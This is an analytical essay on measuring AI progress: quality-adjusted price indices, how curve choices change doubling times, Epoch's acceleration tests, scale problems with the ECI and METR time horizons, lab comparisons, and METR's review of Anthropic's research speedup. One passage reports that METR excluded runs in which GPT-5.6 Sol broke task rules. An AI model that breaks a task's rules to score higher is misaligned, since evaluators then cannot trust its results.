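Economists had the same problem with computers, which kept improving while new models often sold for about as much as the old ones. One solution is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product and averages the changes. It works poorly when the improvement comes from new products. If a company replaces a $10 model with one that is twice as capable at the same price, and neither price ever changes, the index shows no decline.

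A hedonic index instead estimates how much buyers pay for quality and subtracts it. Zhu's version uses the equation

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ_t + error,

where β is the extra price of a more capable model and δ_t is the price level in month t at constant capability. The changes in δ_t form the index.

From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model price index for AI fell about 7% a year, while the hedonic index fell about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu cites a study by Byrne and colleagues, which found that the official matched-model index for microprocessors missed much of the price decline once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models, without a hedonic adjustment, to price software in its consumer price index.

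The entire decline in Zhu's index comes from the quality adjustment. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but the adjustment subtracts 0.58 a year for their rising capability, so the index falls by 0.51 a year. Such an index is not independent evidence that models improved, because the improvement is one of its inputs.

The adjustment is also less reliable for AI than for computers. Statisticians can measure a computer's memory or clock speed directly, but Zhu had to estimate capability from benchmark scores. When Zhu left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the estimated price of a given step in capability fell by a quarter to a half, depending on the method.

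Official price indices normally give more weight to products that sell more, but Zhu lacked the sales data to do this for the whole market. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, weighting by tokens used raised the measured yearly price decline from 7-fold to 22-fold. This subset covers only one marketplace, but it suggests customers were moving towards the models whose quality-adjusted prices fell fastest.

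Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of completed tasks fell, because all the intervals included zero. The data on tokens per task came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. In an Epoch AI study that Zhu cites, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cannot test that estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models on the study's cost frontier.

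### Access to a known ability

Price data are a good measure of how quickly an existing ability becomes affordable. A company that wants to sort its email or translate its manuals can ignore whether a lower price came from better algorithms, newer chips or a price war. But it needs to know the cost of the whole task, including failed attempts, and it needs a test that resembles its own work.

On Razavi-Bench, the cost of scoring at least 90% fell from $79 with Claude Fable 5, the first model to do so, to $4.77 with Hy4 five months later. Both figures use November 2026 prices, so they compare what the two products cost on the same day. The decline was much smaller at other score levels. The cost of scoring 70% fell only 2.6-fold between December 2025 and November 2026.

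Epoch AI doubts that the high running costs of the newest models will last, although they can be significant in the short run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a consumer graphics card reach the level of the best AI systems within about a year. This check does not depend on any provider's price list, because someone who runs such a model at home pays for the card and the electricity but not a provider's margin.

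## Fitting a growth rate to a series of scores

A statement such as "AI's time horizon doubles every four months" summarises a table of dated scores. To produce it, an analyst has to choose which models to include, when the series starts, which date to assign each model, what shape of curve to fit and how to calculate the margin of error. These choices can greatly change the estimated growth rate even when everyone agrees on the scores.

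### Four doubling times from one table

Suppose six invented models each set a new record for time horizon:

| Release date | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 4 minutes |
| July 2023 | 6 minutes |
| January 2024 | 8 minutes |
| July 2024 | 10 minutes |
| January 2025 | 40 minutes |
| July 2025 | 160 minutes |

A straight line through the logarithms of all six horizons gives a doubling time of 6.0 months. Fitting only the last three models, from July 2024 onward, gives 3.0 months. For July 2026, the first line predicts a horizon of just under 6 hours and the second predicts 43 hours. The later start is better if something changed in 2024 and the new pace lasts, but worse if the last two models were above the earlier trend by chance. Three models are too few to tell which is true.

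Two other choices also change the result of the shorter series:

| Change to the three-model series | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months |
| Date the last model by a test three months after its release | 3.8 months |
| Add a small model from July 2025 with a horizon of 20 minutes | 5.1 months |

The small model belongs in the series if the question is how fast typical models improve, but not if it is how fast the best available model improves.

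The analyst also has to choose how to calculate the margin of error. An ordinary regression bases it only on how far the points are from the fitted line, so it gives a margin of zero for the last three models, which happen to lie exactly on a line. If each measured horizon instead had a standard error of a factor of two, the 95% interval for the doubling time would run from 1.8 to 9.8 months. An error of that size is realistic, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

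### The same choices in published trends

Ho and colleagues base their main estimate of 0.55 capability units a year on models from 2023 onwards. Adding the sparse data from 2019 to 2022 lowered the rate to 0.42 units, with an interval (0.37 to 0.46) that barely overlaps the main estimate's. They also refitted the scale 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random, and the yearly rate varied from 0.43 to 0.64. The choice of benchmarks therefore adds about as much uncertainty as the scatter of the models.

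A later start can also make recent progress look faster. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year. In the scores it publishes behind that estimate, a line fitted to only the eight record-setting models from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 rises by about 17 points a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 20. That range includes 14, so these models alone don't show that progress has sped up since August 2025.

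The date assigned to a model affects the estimated growth rate most when the period measured is short. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index, or three times the normal pace. If the period ran to the model's expected full release, it would be three months long, and the apparent pace would be twice normal.

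Errors in the scores can also bias the fitted growth rate. According to METR, the penalty term it included by mistake until March 2026 tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Since the weak models are mostly the older ones, the mistake made growth look slightly too fast.

### Epoch's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful attempt so far to find out whether progress has sped up. It used four metrics:

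- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the mock AIME
- an index built from the second version of WeirdML

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first model.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
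|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new pace for reasoning models |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace, at a date the fit chooses |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady speed-up |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speed-up that depends on p |
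| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ - t) | Infinite score at date t₀ |

The metric uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a single straight line means a constant doubling time. An exponential curve on the same metric would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that beat all earlier ones, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available each day. The fourth also used daily values but drew a sloping line from each record to the next, so that a company could not make progress look faster by releasing models more often.

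To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the scores up to a cutoff date, measured its errors in predicting later scores, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the six months after the cutoff, a period Epoch had chosen in advance. Epoch also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

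Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence that progress accelerated rather than following a single line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data.

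On WeirdML, a single line gave the best predictions. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

The study included no S-shaped curve, and Epoch prevented several of the other curves from bending downwards. It was therefore a good test of whether progress was accelerating or steady, but a poor test of whether it was approaching a plateau. Epoch also knew by April 2026 that reasoning models had done well, so the later data were not a completely blind test of giving those models their own line.

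### Did reasoning models cause it?

The gap between the growth rates of reasoning and non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch's figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models comes from ten record-setters, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, and the first to do so scored only 0.3 points higher. Without GPT-4, the other nine rise by about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. Either GPT-4 was unusually good for its time, or non-reasoning models also began improving faster in 2024.

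The evidence for the acceleration doesn't depend on GPT-4 alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* uses a series that goes back to December 2021 and finds gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but it describes scores from before 2023 as very uncertain.

The date of the change is also disputed. Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on METR's time horizon. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* argues that the faster trend began in February or March 2024, before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September. Several models that did not reason at length were already on the faster trend.

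The shape of the fitted curve may explain part of this puzzle. In Epoch's published ECI scores, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the line for other models in September 2024. If a fit requires the two lines to meet, the steeper one has to start earlier to make up that gap. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. An early bend is therefore compatible with a sudden jump in September, but it doesn't prove there was one.

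Epoch itself treats "reasoning" as a label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies let models use more computation per answer, trained them more with reinforcement learning and had them write out their reasoning. The scores cannot show how much each change contributed.

The finding may also apply only to programming and mathematics, where the three accelerating metrics are concentrated. AI companies have worked hard on both fields, and answers in these fields are easy to check, so progress may not have sped up in the same way elsewhere.

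### Why the scores do not pick out one curve

On each metric separately, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Curves that later diverge widely can be almost identical over a few years. Suppose an index starts at 0 and rises by 6 points a year for 18 months, then by 14 points a year for the next 18. The quadratic 2t + 2.67t², with t in years, matches it at the start, middle and end, and is never more than 1.5 points away in between. ECI intervals for recent models usually extend 2 or 3 points either way, so nobody could tell the two apart. Two years later, the two-slope line reaches 58 and the quadratic 77.

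Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in the time-horizon data. Four curves fitted METR's results from early 2026 equally well but gave different dates for future 50% horizons:

| Curve for the logarithm of the horizon | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
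| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. That interval assumes that the straight line is the right curve and that METR's human times are exact. Moss acknowledges that the second assumption makes all the intervals too narrow. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but the data provided no information about that date.

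*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. It fitted two S-curves to METR's data, one for ordinary ability and one for reasoning, and predicted a plateau in the near future. The S-curves matched past data better than METR's exponential did, but they had more parameters, so the better fit is weak evidence for them. The paper acknowledges that its model assumes a plateau, because an S-curve levels off unless a new breakthrough adds another one. METR's November update reported horizons of about a working week and showed no sign of the plateau. Starting from roughly five hours in late 2025, a year of growth at Moss's 4.3-month doubling time gives 35 hours, so the update is consistent with steady exponential growth at that rate, without further acceleration.

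### How soon a real acceleration would show

If AI began to speed up its own development, researchers would want to know within months. Ho and colleagues used simulated data covering 2020 to 2030 to test whether their method could detect an acceleration that quickly. In a typical run, they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks, gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, and made progress accelerate suddenly in 2027. Their method used only the benchmark scores to estimate each model's ability, then fitted two joined lines to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

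With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a twofold one.

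The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method never misses a real doubling of the pace, a forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that one has occurred should raise that estimate only to 23% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

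They also ran the method on real scores and found a bend in April 2024, when the growth rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold acceleration. That was just under their twofold threshold, so the method would not have flagged the change that Epoch later described as strong evidence of acceleration.

A single impressive model is even weaker evidence of a change in pace. Adding Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 to the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's table raises the fitted trend only from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. Todd points out that one such result could be a fluke or come from an unusually large training run that the company cannot keep repeating. Either would raise the top score once without changing the growth rate, and only later models' scores can show whether the rate has changed.

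METR's chart has the same weakness over short periods. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was clearly better. The chart can show a trend over several years but not a change of pace within a few months.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

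All of these studies compare the sizes of improvements. A claim that progress sped up, for example, means that this year's gain was larger than last year's. Comparing gains requires an interval scale, on which a one-unit step means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius; knowing which model is better is not enough. Lewis argues that no measure of general AI capability has this property, and that claims about AI "accelerating" or "hitting a wall" therefore lack a firm basis.

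The problem is easy to demonstrate. Suppose one new model a year takes the same test:

| Year | Tasks solved | Odds of solving a task | Points (logarithm of the odds, base 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 96.4% | 27 to 1 | 3 |
| 2026 | 98.8% | 81 to 1 | 4 |

Progress is slowing when measured by the share of tasks solved, with yearly gains of 25, 15, 6.4 and 2.4 percentage points. It is accelerating when measured by the odds and constant when measured in points. All three columns rank the models in the same order and contain the same information.

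Lewis argues that the two best-known charts of AI progress, the ECI and METR's time horizon, differ in much the same way. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially, but the logarithm of the horizon closely follows the ECI. The logarithm also follows the simple share of METR's tasks that a model completes, which rises by about 6 percentage points each time the horizon doubles. Whether AI progress looks gradual or explosive therefore depends largely on the choice of vertical axis.

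Treating time horizons as amounts of ability leads to strange conclusions. By the figures Lewis uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That 426-minute increase would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponential growth in horizons would correspond to steady growth in ability.

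Individual benchmarks have the same problem for a simpler reason. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its main set. A gain of 20 percentage points doesn't show whether a model became much better at mathematics or learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

The ECI's equation does not solve this. Ho and colleagues replaced its S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the original. A rise from 27% to 50% counts about as much as a rise from 88% to 95% on the S-shaped curve, but more than three times as much on the straight line.

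### Could the 2024 acceleration be an artefact?

Lewis also offers a rival explanation for Epoch's result. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. In the ECI's fit, these newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate models more sharply. The index may therefore have shifted towards the abilities that were improving fastest.

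METR's suite could have a similar seam. Its shortest tasks are single steps in software work, while most of the longer ones require getting many steps right. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on single steps would look like a sudden speed-up once models reached the longer tasks. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon have the same distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML should then show no acceleration, because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, and Epoch found none.

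Lewis rightly calls this evidence far from conclusive. The new benchmarks would also have steeper slopes if they were simply more precise and the index measured a real change correctly. They may also cover abilities that matter more. A useful check would be to refit the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score. If the bend in 2024 disappeared, Lewis's explanation would be much stronger.

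### Hours, dollars and win odds

One reply is that some units are meaningful in themselves. Lizka is less worried about time horizons, the profits of AI agents and Elo ratings than about scores on mixed sets of tasks. A doubling of the hours, the profits or the win odds behind an Elo rating is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on deciding how much ability a point represents.

When progress is measured in hours, the reply is enough to defend the claim that models can do tasks that take people twice as long, even if METR timed the wrong people. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders on tasks taken from METR's code. Timing the engineers instead would cut the horizons measured on those tasks to a tenth, but if the ratio were the same for all tasks, the doubling time would not change. The reply does not show that each doubling is an equal gain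 in ability, and Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that it isn't on METR's tasks.

Win odds also have a true zero and meaningful multiples. If a model's odds of winning double, it wins twice as many times per loss. But this is a poor measure of how much better its work is. Lewis compares this with chess, where the best programs practically never lose to humans, yet few people would call them infinitely better at the game. Much of their advantage comes from never making a serious mistake.

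Economic measures come closest to what many people care about, and Lewis considers them the least bad. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Spending did accelerate, but that does not necessarily mean that any company's growth sped up. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power is available.

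Extending a revenue trend can be as misleading as extending any other. A reader of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* who likes revenue as a measure says that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### Judging a scale by its predictions

Another reader replies that engineers rarely wait for a perfect scale. They look for measurements that predict the outcome they need, and keep checking whether the predictions still work. Even the temperature scale took a long time to settle, because thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points used to calibrate them.

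By this standard, the ECI does fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' data, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Nguyen and Fithian applied the same standard to ways of converting human time into difficulty, choosing between them by how well each predicted results on unseen tasks.

A scale that predicts well can be used to make specific forecasts. Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 180 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.1. By the ECI's equation, a model needs a score of about 194 to solve 80% of it. If the record is 174 and rises by 14 points a year, a model would reach that score in about 17 months. This forecast is a real test because it can turn out wrong, and it doesn't assume that a one-point gain at 190 is as large an improvement as a one-point gain at 130.

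But successful predictions cannot show that the steps are equal. In the table of five models above, an analyst could predict next year's share of tasks solved either by adding one to the points or by tripling the odds. Both methods predict 99.6% for 2027, so no result could favour one column over the other or settle whether progress was steady or accelerating.

Rough comparisons depend less on the choice of scale than exact rates do. Lewis accepts that people can often tell a very large gap from a small one without an interval scale. For example, they can judge that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in its level of democracy. On the ECI, 24 points separate the first GPT-4 from GPT-5, and less than half a point separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.1. Almost any reasonable scale would make the first gap larger. The difference between growth rates of 14 and 17 points a year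 is much less certain, because a modest change in the curve could remove it.

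## Why the same labs show different growth rates on different measures

The table below shows the change in score between the best models each lab had listed at two dates, about a year apart where possible, scaled to twelve months. A dash means the table has no comparable pair of scores for that lab.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text board | — | 1,503 to 1,507 in 9 months: +5 points a year | 1,445 to 1,527 in 13 months: +76 points a year |
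| Public ECI | 150 to 174 in 15 months: +19 points a year | 130 to 174 in about 27 months: +20 points a year | — |
| Artificial Analysis index | — | — | — |
| 50% time horizon | 3.6 to 11.3 hours in 11 months: × 3.5 a year | 1 to 12 hours in 11 months: × 14 a year | — |
| Cost at a fixed score | — | — | — |

For measures in points, the yearly rate is the change divided by the number of months, times 12. Google's gain of 82 points in 13 months is therefore about 76 points a year. For time horizons, the yearly growth factor is the observed factor raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months, so OpenAI's 3.17-fold growth in 11 months becomes 3.17^(12/11), or about 3.5-fold, a year.

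The Arena comparisons run from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 for Anthropic and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon for Google. On the ECI, OpenAI's comparison runs from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch reported as roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174. Anthropic's ECI rate is an average over more than two years because it starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 model that anchors the scale. The time-horizon comparisons run from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. Their growth factors are approximate because METR published the starting values before its March 2026 correction. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns*, a summary of an Anthropic report, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 1.5 hours instead of one, which would reduce Anthropic's growth to eightfold.

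Two rows, the Artificial Analysis index and cost at a fixed score, are empty for all three labs. Version 5 of the index covers only recent models, and a comparison with last year's version would mostly reflect the change in tests. Cost at a fixed score is hard to attribute to a single lab because the price decline comes from the market as a whole. In Epoch's price series for GPT-4's level on GPQA-Diamond, the cheapest model came first from OpenAI, then from Mistral, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all in under two years.

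In the available data, the labs' ranking by growth rate changes with the measure. Google gained far more than Anthropic on Arena, where Anthropic's four-point gain is within the margin of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rose at almost the same rate on the ECI, but Anthropic's time horizon doubled every 3.2 months and OpenAI's every 6.6 months.

### Units, tasks and standards of comparison

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol stood 12 points above GPT-5 in autumn 2026, which should mean 2.4 doublings, or 5.3-fold growth in hours. METR's usual method gives 3.2-fold. If METR leaves out the runs in which Sol broke the rules, the growth is 20-fold. The rule of thumb falls between the two, so OpenAI's slow growth in hours may owe more to how METR counts rule-breaking than to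 the lab's real pace. (An exact match is too much to ask, since equal steps on either scale need not be equal gains in ability.)

The same growth rate can also describe unrelated things. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, and *Welcome to LLMflation* found that the price of a fixed MMLU score fell tenfold a year. The first means that the newest models can do tasks that take people ten times as long as the tasks the newest models could do a year earlier. The second means that something models could already do costs a tenth as much. A lab can achieve the first alone with a larger, more expensive model, or the second alone with a smaller, cheaper one. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, already put growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement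 learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing, but METR's November figures show no sign of one yet.

The choice of tasks favours different labs. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports Epoch's scores for two rival models:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General ECI | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering ECI | 164 | 167 |

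Astra's lead came partly from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. The marketing-software company Improvado reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis, while Fable 5.1 ranked first on Arena's leaderboard for agents, with overlapping margins of error. These differences fit the second component in the ECI data, which Epoch named "Claudiness".

The gap between two labs' models can be much larger on a narrow test than on a general index. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering, LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives them 80.3% and 58.6%. By the ECI's equation, scores that far apart imply a difference of 5 ECI points if the benchmark has a steep slope like ARC-AGI's, and 13 if it has a shallow slope like WeirdML's. At 14 points a year,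 that is four to eleven months of progress, compared with less than two months on the general index.

Arena ratings are relative to other models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could lose 6 points in 13 months without changing. Other tests hold models to a fixed standard. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the test came out.

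On Arena, Fable 5 is one point above Opus 4.6, a model from February. On the Remote Labor Index, it did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6. Both results are believable because Arena depends on the preferences of chat users, who may not notice or like an improvement, while the Remote Labor Index depends on whether a client could use the work, such as an architectural drawing. Because that standard is fixed, it also shows that Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the projects despite the improvement.

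### Budgets, release dates and ceilings

Rankings can reverse when spending is capped. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6.1 Sol if cost is ignored, but at $1.27 per task, Sol scores at least 54 points, compared with 35 for Opus 5.5 at its low setting. The ECI uses each model's best result at any effort level, so a lab's measured progress includes gains from spending more on each answer. Holding cost constant slows measured progress on several benchmarks, though probably not equally for every lab.

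Public series omit models that a lab has not released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it publicly, and its first public model of that class, Fable 5, followed in June. Anthropic's jump therefore appears about two months later on a chart of public models than on one that includes announced models. It would appear even earlier on a chart of internal models.

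Safety filters can also keep a released model from showing its full ability. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that these filters lowered the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They also publish a ranking without those fields and consider both rankings defensible. The full ranking, which counts refusals, is better for someone who wants to use the models, but leaving out the affected fields is better for estimating how fast a lab's technology is improving.

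A lab's best score rises in steps as it releases new models, so its growth rate depends on when it is calculated. Anthropic's best public score on the ECI rose from 164 with Fable 5.1 to 174 with Fable 5.2. Epoch refitted the scale in between, which moved GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169, so the real gain was probably closer to 7 points than 10. An analyst who measured Anthropic's progress over the past year just before Fable 5.2 launched would have got a rate about 7 points per year lower than one who did so just after, a difference equal to half the whole frontier's annual gain.

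A benchmark's ceiling hides further progress at the labs that reach it first. The Anthropic series in the table ends with Opus 4.6 because METR's tasks ran out at 16 hours, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was probably at least that long. GDPx still has room for higher scores, and its best score rose from 12% at launch on 1 November 2026 to 19.3% by 26 November. Kan and colleagues describe Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up a tenth of the Artificial Analysis index, as saturated. The same new models can therefore raise the top score by about 60% on one benchmark and very little on another.

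A lab's earlier and later scores are easier to compare when they come from the same version of an index. In the summer of 2026, under version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, the score of Anthropic's best available model rose from 56 to 61 and OpenAI's from 55 to 59. These gains are almost equal, but they cover only a few weeks, so scaling them to a year would be meaningless.

### Anthropic's internal index

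Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes private benchmarks. Its scores can't be compared point for point with those on the public index, but they cover models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic fitted a line to eight models and found that its frontier rose 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

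Mythos models belong to a larger and more expensive class than Opus, so Anthropic's growth rate depends on whether one tracks its best model or only its Opus line. The best model had improved unusually fast, but the Opus line had not, at least by April.

The size of the speed-up also depends on when the faster period begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) quotes two of Anthropic's estimates:

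| Faster period starts at | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second ratio depends almost entirely on one model. The article's title comes from this ratio, since two months at 4.3 times the old pace makes 8.6 months of progress. Scores read off Anthropic's chart show a smaller jump, from about 153 to 161. Those 8 points would have taken roughly six months at the old rate. Gaining them in 61 days is a pace of 48 points a year, while a pace of 67 would require gaining them in about 43 days. Anthropic may have used a different date for Mythos Preview, or the scores read off the chart may be slightly wrong.

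### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between mid-August and late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, and did not test them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting estimates, each of which compares AECI growth since October 2025 with Anthropic's earlier pace.

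| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other labs included | 1.4 times |
| Judgment of most of METR's team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fitted the data about equally well. If the figure were 1.1 times, there would be almost nothing to explain. The AECI alone therefore does not establish a doubling, and METR's team relied on other evidence to reach a figure near two.

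METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and was free to disclose where they depended on removed material. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work but receives model access and tokens from AI companies. METR's independence makes its judgment more credible than a company's own statement, but outsiders still cannot check the most important steps in its reasoning.

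Anthropic described its research speedup differently in public and in private. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private report gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, so describing 1.97 as "less than two" is correct but gives readers almost no information about how close the company is to that threshold.

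METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, although press reports often describe the result as twice the pace of a year earlier. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly towards the end of that period, which lowers the baseline and could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

### A jump, a faster trend, or both

One simple explanation is that Anthropic trained a much larger model once, which would produce a jump with Mythos Preview but no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this can be argued from public models alone, but not once METR's internal models are included. Adding the newest of these internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

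dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found a compromise that fits well: a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, raises that to 1.69. A single change of slope needs a factor of 1.9 because it has to account for the jump as well.

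There is one good reason to believe the change is lasting. In April, Anthropic estimated growth of 28.8 points a year for the faster period starting at Opus 4.5, and the trend on METR's November chart is about 29. Models released in between scored close to the extended April trend line. If the change had been a one-off jump, they would have fallen further and further below it.

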